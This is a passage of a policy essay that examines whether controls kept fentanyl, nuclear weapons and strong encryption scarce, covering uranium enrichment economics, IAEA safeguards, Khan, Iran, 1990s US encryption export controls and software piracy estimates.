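Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested this explanation by region. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen when purity rose. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's national figure for purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8%, but monthly death rates fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. They rose only in the West, by 9%. Over the following year, purity fell by more than half and deaths fell by 44–49% in all four regions.

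The falls in drug purity and overdose deaths may not be connected. Vangelov and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.37 between the two, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.63, between deaths and consumer price inflation, which doesn't directly cause overdoses. They also note that in 2023 and 2024, the DEA temporarily shifted its testing towards wholesale samples, which tend to be purer.

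If the DEA's figures misrepresent what users were buying, they are poor evidence for a shortage, and their failure to match regional deaths is poor evidence against one. Better local data link purity to deaths, at least in some places. In British Columbia, where drug-checking services test samples from the public, each rise of one percentage point in fentanyl concentration was associated with 0.072 more drug-related deaths per 100,000 people, though the relationship varied widely between districts and was negative in some.

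In *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead measured the share of American drug seizures that contained fentanyl. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while the monthly opioid death rate halved. By comparing changes across states, they estimated that the falling share was associated with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9% of the decline. The effect of a shortage could be larger, because they counted a bag of weak fentanyl the same as a bag of strong fentanyl.

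Other explanations concern users. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (2025) emphasises that fewer people were using opioids, partly because doctors had prescribed fewer of them. The estimated number of Americans with an opioid use disorder had already fallen from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. Wider distribution of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and a shift from injecting to smoking may also have saved lives. A shortage probably contributed to the steep fall in deaths in 2024, but it cannot easily explain regional declines that began while measured purity was still rising.

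If Chinese controls did weaken the fentanyl supply, they did so about ten years after the drug entered the market. An effect that late would have been possible only because users kept needing new doses, but this need also gives traffickers a reason to replace whatever the police seize.

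## Has controlling fissile material kept nuclear weapons rare?

About a million people sell cocaine in the United States alone, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified records, considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that proposals to control AI chips draw on the same idea.

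### From natural uranium to weapons material

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Fissile material can sustain this reaction. In a bomb, the reaction has to grow extremely fast, before the energy blows the material apart. Natural uranium can't do this because only 0.72% of it is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form that absorbs too many neutrons. A bomb-maker has to enrich uranium, usually until about 90% of it is uranium-235, or make plutonium-239 by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons in a reactor and extracting the plutonium chemically.

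Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically identical and differ in weight by only about 1%. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain how centrifuges use that difference. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. The heavier molecules press harder against the wall. A circulating flow then carries the lighter isotope to the top, where a pipe draws off the product, and the heavier one to the bottom, where another pipe draws off the waste.

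One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, in parallel to process more gas and in series to enrich it further. Reaching 90% uranium-235 requires raising its ratio to uranium-238 about 1,240-fold, from 1:138 to 9:1. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.2, that takes 39 stages, in line with the 30–40 that Wood and colleagues give for early centrifuges. The older method, gaseous diffusion, multiplies the ratio by at most 1.004 per stage and would need about 1,800 stages.

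### The price of another 25 kilograms

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and that x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The work required is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

The physicist Paul Dirac derived the value function V, which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one.

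The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as its yardstick for one bomb. Suppose a plant makes 25 kilograms at 90% from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. All the uranium-235 ends up in the product or the waste, so the plant needs 25 × (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.0072 − 0.003) = 5,339 kilograms of feed and produces 5,314 kilograms of waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.856 for the feed. Multiplying each mass by its V, then adding the product and waste terms and subtracting the feed term, gives about 44 + 30,670 − 25,925, or roughly 4,800 SWU.

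At $200 per SWU, a round figure for commercial enrichment, enriching the uranium would cost about $960,000, or $38,000 per kilogram of product. That is less than half the US street price of cocaine, which is more than $100,000 per kilogram. The natural uranium would cost extra, but a government that wanted a bomb could easily afford the material even at several times this price.

No commercial supplier would knowingly sell fissile material for a bomb, so the government needs its own plant. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, estimated what a small country would have to spend on plutonium. According to the National Security Archive, a typical estimate was $60 million for the reactor and processing plants and about $10 million a year to run them. The planned weapons complex would produce five to ten bombs a year, so the operating costs came to $1–2 million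 a bomb in 1960s dollars.

Fissile material has a high copy cost only for someone without a working plant, because a state that has one can make more for a modest sum.

Much of the work also comes early, when the plant has the most uranium to process. The same formula gives the following figures for 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed | Share of the work already done |
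|---|---|---|
| 0.72% (natural) | 5,339 kg | 0% |
| 3.5% (typical reactor fuel) | 701 kg | 63% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 25 kg | 100% |

A country with a legal stock of reactor fuel has thus already done more than half the work of enriching uranium for a bomb.

### What inspectors count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and commits its other members to not acquiring any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA checks that those other members comply. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, compare buildings with their declared layouts and keep facilities under surveillance.

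The accounting resembles a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find only 517, somebody may have taken the missing three kilograms, but the uranium may also be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may be wrong. The possible error grows with the size of the plant. In a plant that handles ten tonnes a year, an error of 0.5% is 50 kilograms, enough for two bombs.

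Wood and colleagues explain that inspectors' job is to detect a government's attempt to make a bomb early enough for other governments to respond. Inspectors have no power to stop the attempt themselves. Centrifuges make timely detection harder because each holds only a few grams of gas, which operators can flush out in less than an hour. Operators could then feed reactor-grade uranium back through the same machines and start making weapons-grade uranium within days. Wood and colleagues calculate that 1,968 centrifuges of an early Pakistani type could produce 90 kilograms of it a year this way. A plant large enough to fuel a single commercial reactor could make enough for dozens of bombs a year.

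Another danger is that a centrifuge plant could be kept secret. It uses about 160 watts per square metre, similar to a food services facility, while a gaseous-diffusion plant uses 10,000. It leaks so little gas that instruments cannot detect it from more than a few kilometres away, and Wood and colleagues estimate that a plant could fit in a building of 500 square metres. They recommend monitoring ordinary uranium hexafluoride more closely, because a hidden plant would still need it as feed.

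Baker reports that the IAEA's original inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, although in each case other governments discovered the weapons programme, or the country abandoned it, before it produced a bomb. Iraq came close despite inspections, so governments strengthened the system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which make it much easier for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure where these agreements apply. But few countries are known to have attempted serious violations, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record. Inspectors also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites.

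### Theft

The IAEA also collects reports of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, 359 of them probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. The intent was unclear in another 24% of incidents. The total includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of the 147 incidents reported for 2024, the IAEA (2025) considered three likely to involve trafficking or malicious use.

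These numbers are weak evidence about bombs, because they combine uranium and plutonium with radioactive sources and contaminated scrap. They also omit incidents that governments missed or chose not to report. Still, the prediction about theft has held so far, since there is no public evidence that a single theft of fissile material has enabled several countries to build nuclear weapons. Material is most vulnerable to theft during transport, which accounts for more than half of all reported thefts since 1993 and nearly 70% of those in the past decade.

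### A bomb designed from library books

Information about how to build a bomb was much harder to contain. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive, they could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, in case facial expressions gave away a secret.

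The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler type that destroyed Hiroshima, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. They finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory eventually told them their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

Nobody built the bomb the physicists designed, however. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and could use the laboratory's computers. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's final report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The three who took part saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. But they had shown that a fission bomb's design was no longer much of a secret, only about two decades after the first one exploded.

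The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that written information is not enough to build a nuclear weapon. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains their distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it. Tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's feel for when a component is good enough, has not been written down and perhaps could not be. People acquire it mainly through practice and by working with others who have it.

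MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, initially expected producing the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller against moving to the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing a bomb would be no challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, and much of their work went into engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

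Los Alamos had to solve every problem for the first time and in a hurry, so a later country would need fewer staff than it did. The Nth Country Experiment understates what a country would need, because it tested only design. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other requirements that a published design doesn't provide, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

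Tacit knowledge also has a higher copy cost than a blueprint, because an experienced engineer has to spend time teaching each new group, or the group has to repeat the trial and error. But the engineer still has the knowledge after teaching it, while a state that gives away its plutonium no longer has that plutonium.

### Could most states build a bomb?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that controlling technology can no longer keep nuclear weapons rare. Kemp contends that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could block. Kemp draws on the history of about twenty national centrifuge programmes and on formerly secret American and British studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

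*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's article on how small such a plant could be. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that enriches enough uranium for a bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. That is about twenty times the commercial price of the enrichment it would do in a year, but within most governments' means. Early enrichment, by contrast, used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit.

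American officials had worried about gas centrifuge proliferation for decades. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes a contractor's report, then more than fifty years old, which concluded that building a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult.

If so many states could enrich uranium, something other than a shortage of material must explain why so few have bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp points to politics. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but went no further. Most such states seem content with the option of building a weapon later, because they face no pressing threat and value their economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. Many also see forgoing the bomb as part of being a responsible country. A shortage of material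 also can't explain why South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built.

Kemp does recognise one practical barrier, the ability to run a research and development programme. Libya lacked it, and Iraq possibly did too.

Kemp argues persuasively that a state needs little equipment, but less persuasively that many states could succeed. Countries that started centrifuge programmes were probably more capable than those that never tried. Building a working centrifuge is also much easier than running a cascade reliably for a year without foreign intelligence services noticing. And safeguards help create the political pressure that Kemp emphasises, because a government that fears losing its allies has more reason for restraint if inspectors are likely to catch it.

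### Khan's blueprints

The history of Abdul Qadeer Khan tests Kemp's argument. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, he copied centrifuge blueprints, took them home, and used them to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and blueprints on the black market. Wood and colleagues report that Iran and Libya bought them, while Iraq declined because it feared a sting.

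Designs from one theft therefore reached at least three countries, as copy cost would predict for information. But Khan's customers could not quickly turn the blueprints into working plants. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006. A suspension of the programme from late 2003 accounts for only part of those 19 years. Libya still had no working plant when Britain and the United States persuaded it to give up its programme. Iraq started its own centrifuge programme in 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers helped it build and test a modified Urenco machine shortly before the war of January 1991.

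These cases support MacKenzie and Spinardi. They also make Kemp's claim that nearly any state could manage without foreign help look too strong, although Kemp treats Libya and possibly Iraq as exceptions. But they give little reason to trust export controls, which failed to stop Khan from supplying Iran for years. The Iranian programme stayed secret until a group outside government revealed it in 2002.

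### North Korea

North Korea built nuclear weapons despite poverty, isolation and sanctions. It tested its first bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor that other governments had known about for years. Early detection did not stop the program because those governments could not agree on a response that would do so at an acceptable risk.

North Korea hid its uranium programme better. Reports of a centrifuge effort and contacts with Khan emerged in 2002, but Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008 that there was still no evidence of an enrichment plant. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a finished plant. North Korea is the strongest case for Kemp's view. It had enough technical ability and few foreign ties to lose, so neither controls on technology nor political pressure prevented it from getting the bomb.

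### Iran after the strikes

Iran had much of the technology needed for a nuclear bomb but is not known to have built one. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* that the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium to as much as 60%, but the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated effort to build a weapon.

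On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The IAEA estimates that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. If all of it were at 60%, enriching it to produce 250 kilograms at 90% would take only about 1,100 separative work units. That is less than a quarter of the work needed to make enough for one bomb from natural uranium, so even a small surviving plant could matter.

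Iran may have such a plant. On June 12, 2025, it declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

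The uranium itself is also unaccounted for. In early 2026, the IAEA and Western powers believed that most of it was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran again refused in November to send it abroad. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA's November board meeting, inspectors checked only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

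Before the strikes, inspectors had access to Iran's declared sites and could account for its declared uranium, which gave other governments time to negotiate or attack. The bombing greatly reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich more, but the loss of inspections that followed has left the IAEA unable to verify where the existing enriched uranium is. That uranium lasts, and the amount needed for a bomb weighs only 38 kilograms when enriched to 60%, so it is far easier to move and hide than the plant that made it.

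## What did controls on encryption achieve?

An encryption program is far easier to move than 38 kilograms of uranium, and the American export controls of the 1990s failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. But they helped keep it out of most ordinary software for years, which was one of their aims. The controls therefore partly succeeded, although writers who compare AI models to encryption, including Gomes and Gretzinger, treat them as a failure.

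### Why key length matters

Encryption uses a secret value, called a key, to turn a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the method is well designed, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another. The following table assumes a computer that tries a trillion keys a second.

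| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, or 1.1 trillion | 1.1 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2^56, or 72,000 trillion | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38 | 11 billion billion years |

On average, the eavesdropper finds the key about halfway through the search. Searching all 128-bit keys would take 2^88 times as long as searching all 40-bit keys, or nearly 800 million times the present age of the universe. Computers in the 1990s were much slower, but 40-bit keys were already weak. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that in 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month.

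Strong encryption costs its users almost nothing extra, because a program with 128-bit keys takes about as little work to write and run as one with 40-bit keys. Uranium is different in this respect, since a plant has to do more work to enrich it further.

Until the 1970s, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armed forces. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly even if they have never met. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on this kind of research but got only a voluntary arrangement for researchers to submit papers for comment. According to Diffie and Landau, the government soon realised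 that it couldn't control research but could still control which products companies sold.

### Licences and weakened products

The United States classified encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence for each product and each foreign customer. Approval could take weeks or months. A company that sold software through shops often couldn't identify its customers in advance. The licence requirement applied even if a buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

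In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and a software company, RSA Data Security, agreed on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Lotus then sold products abroad with weakened "export-grade" encryption or none at all. Many other companies sold the weak version at home too, because maintaining two versions was expensive. No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government used export controls to influence what Americans could buy.

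Even weak encryption would have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't do this if the messages are unreadable. The controls could therefore serve their purpose even if some foreigners had strong encryption, as long as most people used none.

In April 1993 the White House proposed another approach, the Clipper chip. A telephone containing the chip would encrypt calls with an 80-bit key, and two government departments would each store half of a copy of that key. With legal authorisation, investigators could combine the halves and listen. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to encourage them by buying large numbers of the phones. Only two of the 320 public comments were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at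 AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

Few people bought the Clipper phones, because customers didn't want the government to hold the key. Ease of copying had little to do with the poor sales, since Clipper was a physical chip that only one supplier sold.

### PGP and the printed book

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, which encrypted email and files with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. PGP's distributors uploaded it only to American sites, but foreign internet users soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case without explanation. A conviction might have discouraged other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already abroad.

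Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a book. It used a typeface that made the pages easy to scan back into a computer file. The US government didn't try to stop the book, since the First Amendment protects printed speech.

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, and a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it. The department said he could export the book freely but needed a licence for the disk. It had some reason to treat them differently, because a computer could use the disk immediately, while someone had to scan or type in the printed code and correct the mistakes. But only one person abroad had to do that work before everyone else could copy the resulting file.

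### Was code speech?

Karn sued, as did two other Americans, and the courts disagreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes the rulings.

Karn lost in 1996. The judge held that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it, and declined to second-guess a foreign policy decision. After the Commerce Department also refused him a licence, the court ordered a hearing on whether the disk was any more useful than the book for producing a working program.

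Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised. A district court ruled that source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one, partly because the licensing process had no firm deadlines and gave applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought most people use source code to protect their communications, not to express anything. That September the appeals court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules first and told Bernstein he could post his code.

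Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost in 1998 but won an appeal in April 2000. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left open whether national security could justify the restrictions. (Whether the same protection extends to model weights, which people can't read as they read source code, is a separate question.)

None of the three cases produced a final ruling that ended the controls, but the cases made the controls legally risky to defend. Diffie and Landau think the government was relieved to avoid a Supreme Court decision.

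### The retreat of 1996–2000

The government relaxed the rules in stages.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department took over commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for a third party to obtain the key. |
| September 1998 | The government announced that companies could export 56-bit products without that promise. |
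| January 2000 | Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries. |
| October 2000 | Exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, became simpler still. |

The 1998 change came too late to satisfy customers, who by then expected 128-bit keys. The rules of January 2000 also let people post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remained, particularly on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks. Diffie and Landau point out that national networks were the main targets of American interception, so the government gave up less than it appeared to.

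### What could foreigners buy?

In June 1999, three months before the White House announced its final retreat on encryption controls, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) reported the results of a survey led by George Washington University. The survey found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms such as IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key. The researchers judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average.

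Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The count looks sound, but it measures how many products existed, not how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA that found American software still dominated world markets. Those agencies had an interest in the result too, but the two findings are compatible, since a determined buyer abroad could find strong encryption while most people used whatever came with their American software.

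Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 44% of the foreign products were free. They saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, though they relied on marketing material rather than tests.

Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions "did nothing to reduce" the worldwide availability of encryption. A count of products can't show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the restrictions. Schneier and colleagues also acknowledge that the most widely used products were still American.

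### How much delay?

Kehl and colleagues, who oppose restrictions on encryption, agree that one purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of encryption abroad. The controls did fairly well at this. Foreign customers could not freely buy American mass-market software with strong encryption until January 2000, nearly eight years after the 40-bit agreement and about nine after PGP's release. Diffie and Landau wrote in 2000 that encryption still protected only a "minuscule" fraction of the world's communications. They conclude that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of encryption, and succeeded for forty of those years.

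Diffie had testified to Congress against the Clipper chip, so he had no reason to exaggerate the policy's success. But for a long part of those forty years, encryption was mostly specialised equipment for governments, and that period provides little evidence about whether export controls can restrain software. The controls were also only one cause of the slow adoption in the 1990s. Diffie and Landau note that encryption was hard to build into communication systems and required a large investment before it brought much benefit. Someone who installed PGP could send encrypted email only to others who had it too.

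Encryption would have taken a long time to spread even without the controls, which probably added several years. This fits the prediction, based on copy cost, that controls would slow the spread of encryption but not reverse it. PGP was free to copy, but most people never looked for it, and the companies that could have given it to them by default had to obey the law.

### The weaknesses found in 2015

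Export-grade encryption outlasted the rules that had required it. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. Many servers and browsers still contained the weak export option from the 1990s, although hardly anyone used it deliberately. In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who can interfere with the connection tricks a vulnerable browser into accepting a 512-bit public key.

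Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to give the same protection. Diffie and Landau equate a public key of about 650 bits with a 64-bit secret key, so a 512-bit public key is weak. By 2015 an attacker could crack one within hours and then steal passwords and other personal information. Kehl and colleagues cite an estimate that the flaw exposed connections between Android or Apple devices and hundreds of thousands or even millions of websites. In May 2015 researchers found another attack, Logjam, that forced connections down to export-grade keys.

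The controls were not the only cause, since engineers could have removed the old option after 2000, but the option would not have existed without the controls. The harm also fell on Americans, whom the policy was supposed to protect.

### How much did cheap copying matter?

A paper from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, made the copy-cost argument at the time. It called export controls futile at best because anyone abroad could download the source code for strong encryption free from sites outside American jurisdiction. That explains why the government couldn't contain PGP, but it doesn't explain as well why the controls as a whole ended.

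The government relaxed its rules for encryption hardware as well as software. A device that encrypts a company's network traffic has to be made in a factory, so its copy cost is much higher than a program's. If software's low copy cost had been the main problem, the government could have relaxed the rules for software and kept them for hardware.

The foreign products also depended more on a low first-copy cost than on a low copy cost. Many foreign companies could write their own programs using published methods, so they did not need to copy American ones. Keeping every American program at home would not have stopped a Swiss or German programmer from doing this. Uranium enrichment is different because a country that has the published physics still needs years of engineering.

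The rise in commercial demand was probably the most important change. Software was already easy to copy in the 1980s, when the controls caused little trouble. The growth of the internet made programs much easier to distribute, but it also gave banks, shops and their customers a reason to want encryption. German banks could not get strong encryption in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, supplied it and took half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a 1998 report by a US government advisory committee that Hoffman and colleagues quote.

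Such losses gave American companies a reason to lobby. One study projected that the controls would cost the economy $35–95 billion over five years, and 258 members of the House of Representatives, a majority, sponsored a bill to relax them. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the 1999 change, also wanted Silicon Valley's support in his campaign for president. The US government wanted to buy commercial software with good security, but manufacturers had little reason to make it if they couldn't export it. Revelations about Echelon, an American surveillance network, also made European governments less willing to cooperate with American restrictions.

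Cheap copying strengthened some of these pressures. It let small foreign companies reach customers without building factories, and it let informal groups of volunteers distribute programs with no company for the government to license. But the large American software companies could copy their products just as cheaply, and they mostly obeyed the controls until they got the rules changed.

### Orders to companies that run services

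Governments that want access to encrypted data now put more pressure on companies that run services. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to maintain its ability to help with investigations. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed on November 19, 2026, that the government had given one to Apple.

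The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. The feature keeps encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple can't read their files even if a court orders it to (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain in February 2025 (Six Colors, 2026, *Finally, Apple can reveal the UK backdoor demand*). The notice's contents remain secret, but the government says it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies.

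The tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), users outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November 2026.

The European Union has moved away from requiring companies to scan encrypted messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse material that would have covered messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 the member states' governments revised their version of the law to drop an explicit duty to scan all private messages (Tsai, *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, 2025). Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content from the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in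 the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

A temporary regulation, valid until April 2028, allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. In negotiations over a permanent law, the European Parliament wants to limit scanning to specific users and require a judge's approval, but the Commission and the member states' governments oppose these limits, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). The next round of talks is due on December 8, 2026.

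Apple's response shows why governments prefer to approach a company. Apple could withdraw a feature from an entire country without anyone having to find or delete copies of an encryption program. But British users can still encrypt their files with other software before uploading them.

Experts disagree about whether the people the police most want to catch will switch to foreign products. Schneier and colleagues expect careful criminals to switch, leaving mainly careless criminals and innocent users exposed. Martin reports that officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services. The slow spread of PGP gives the officials some support, since most people kept using what they already had. But someone who fears prison has a stronger reason to switch than an ordinary email user did in the 1990s.

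Those who do switch can choose programs that no company controls. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Schneier and colleagues found that within two years, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania were maintaining successors based on its code.

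## What has reduced software piracy?

Few people could write their own version of Windows or Photoshop, but an ordinary computer can copy either program for almost nothing. Software piracy is therefore a good test of whether prohibition can work when copy cost is close to zero. Sellers also cannot rely on secrecy, because they have already distributed the program to millions of customers. Some kinds of piracy have still declined, though the evidence is much better for music and film than for software.

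### Counting copies that nobody reports

The most widely quoted figures come from BSA, formerly the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. BSA's *Methodology* describes how the market research firm IDC produces them. For the 2017 estimates, IDC asked more than 20,000 computer users in 32 countries how many programs they had installed that year. It multiplied the average by the number of PCs that received software, which gave the total number of installed programs. It then estimated how many of them were legal by dividing each country's legal software sales by an average price, which takes account of free programs. The rest were unlicensed:

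Unlicensed rate = (installed programs − legal programs) / installed programs

Nobody observes unlicensed copies directly, so a modest error in the average price of software causes a large error in the estimated piracy rate. Suppose people in a country install five million programs in a year and legal sales are $150 million. If the average price is $50, three million of the programs are legal and two million are unlicensed, a piracy rate of 40%. If the true average price is $40, 3.75 million are legal and the rate is only 25%.

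BSA's worldwide piracy rate was almost the same in 2017 (37%) as in 2007 (38%). In between, it reached 43% in 2013 and then fell to 39% in 2015, which BSA (2016) called a modest decrease.

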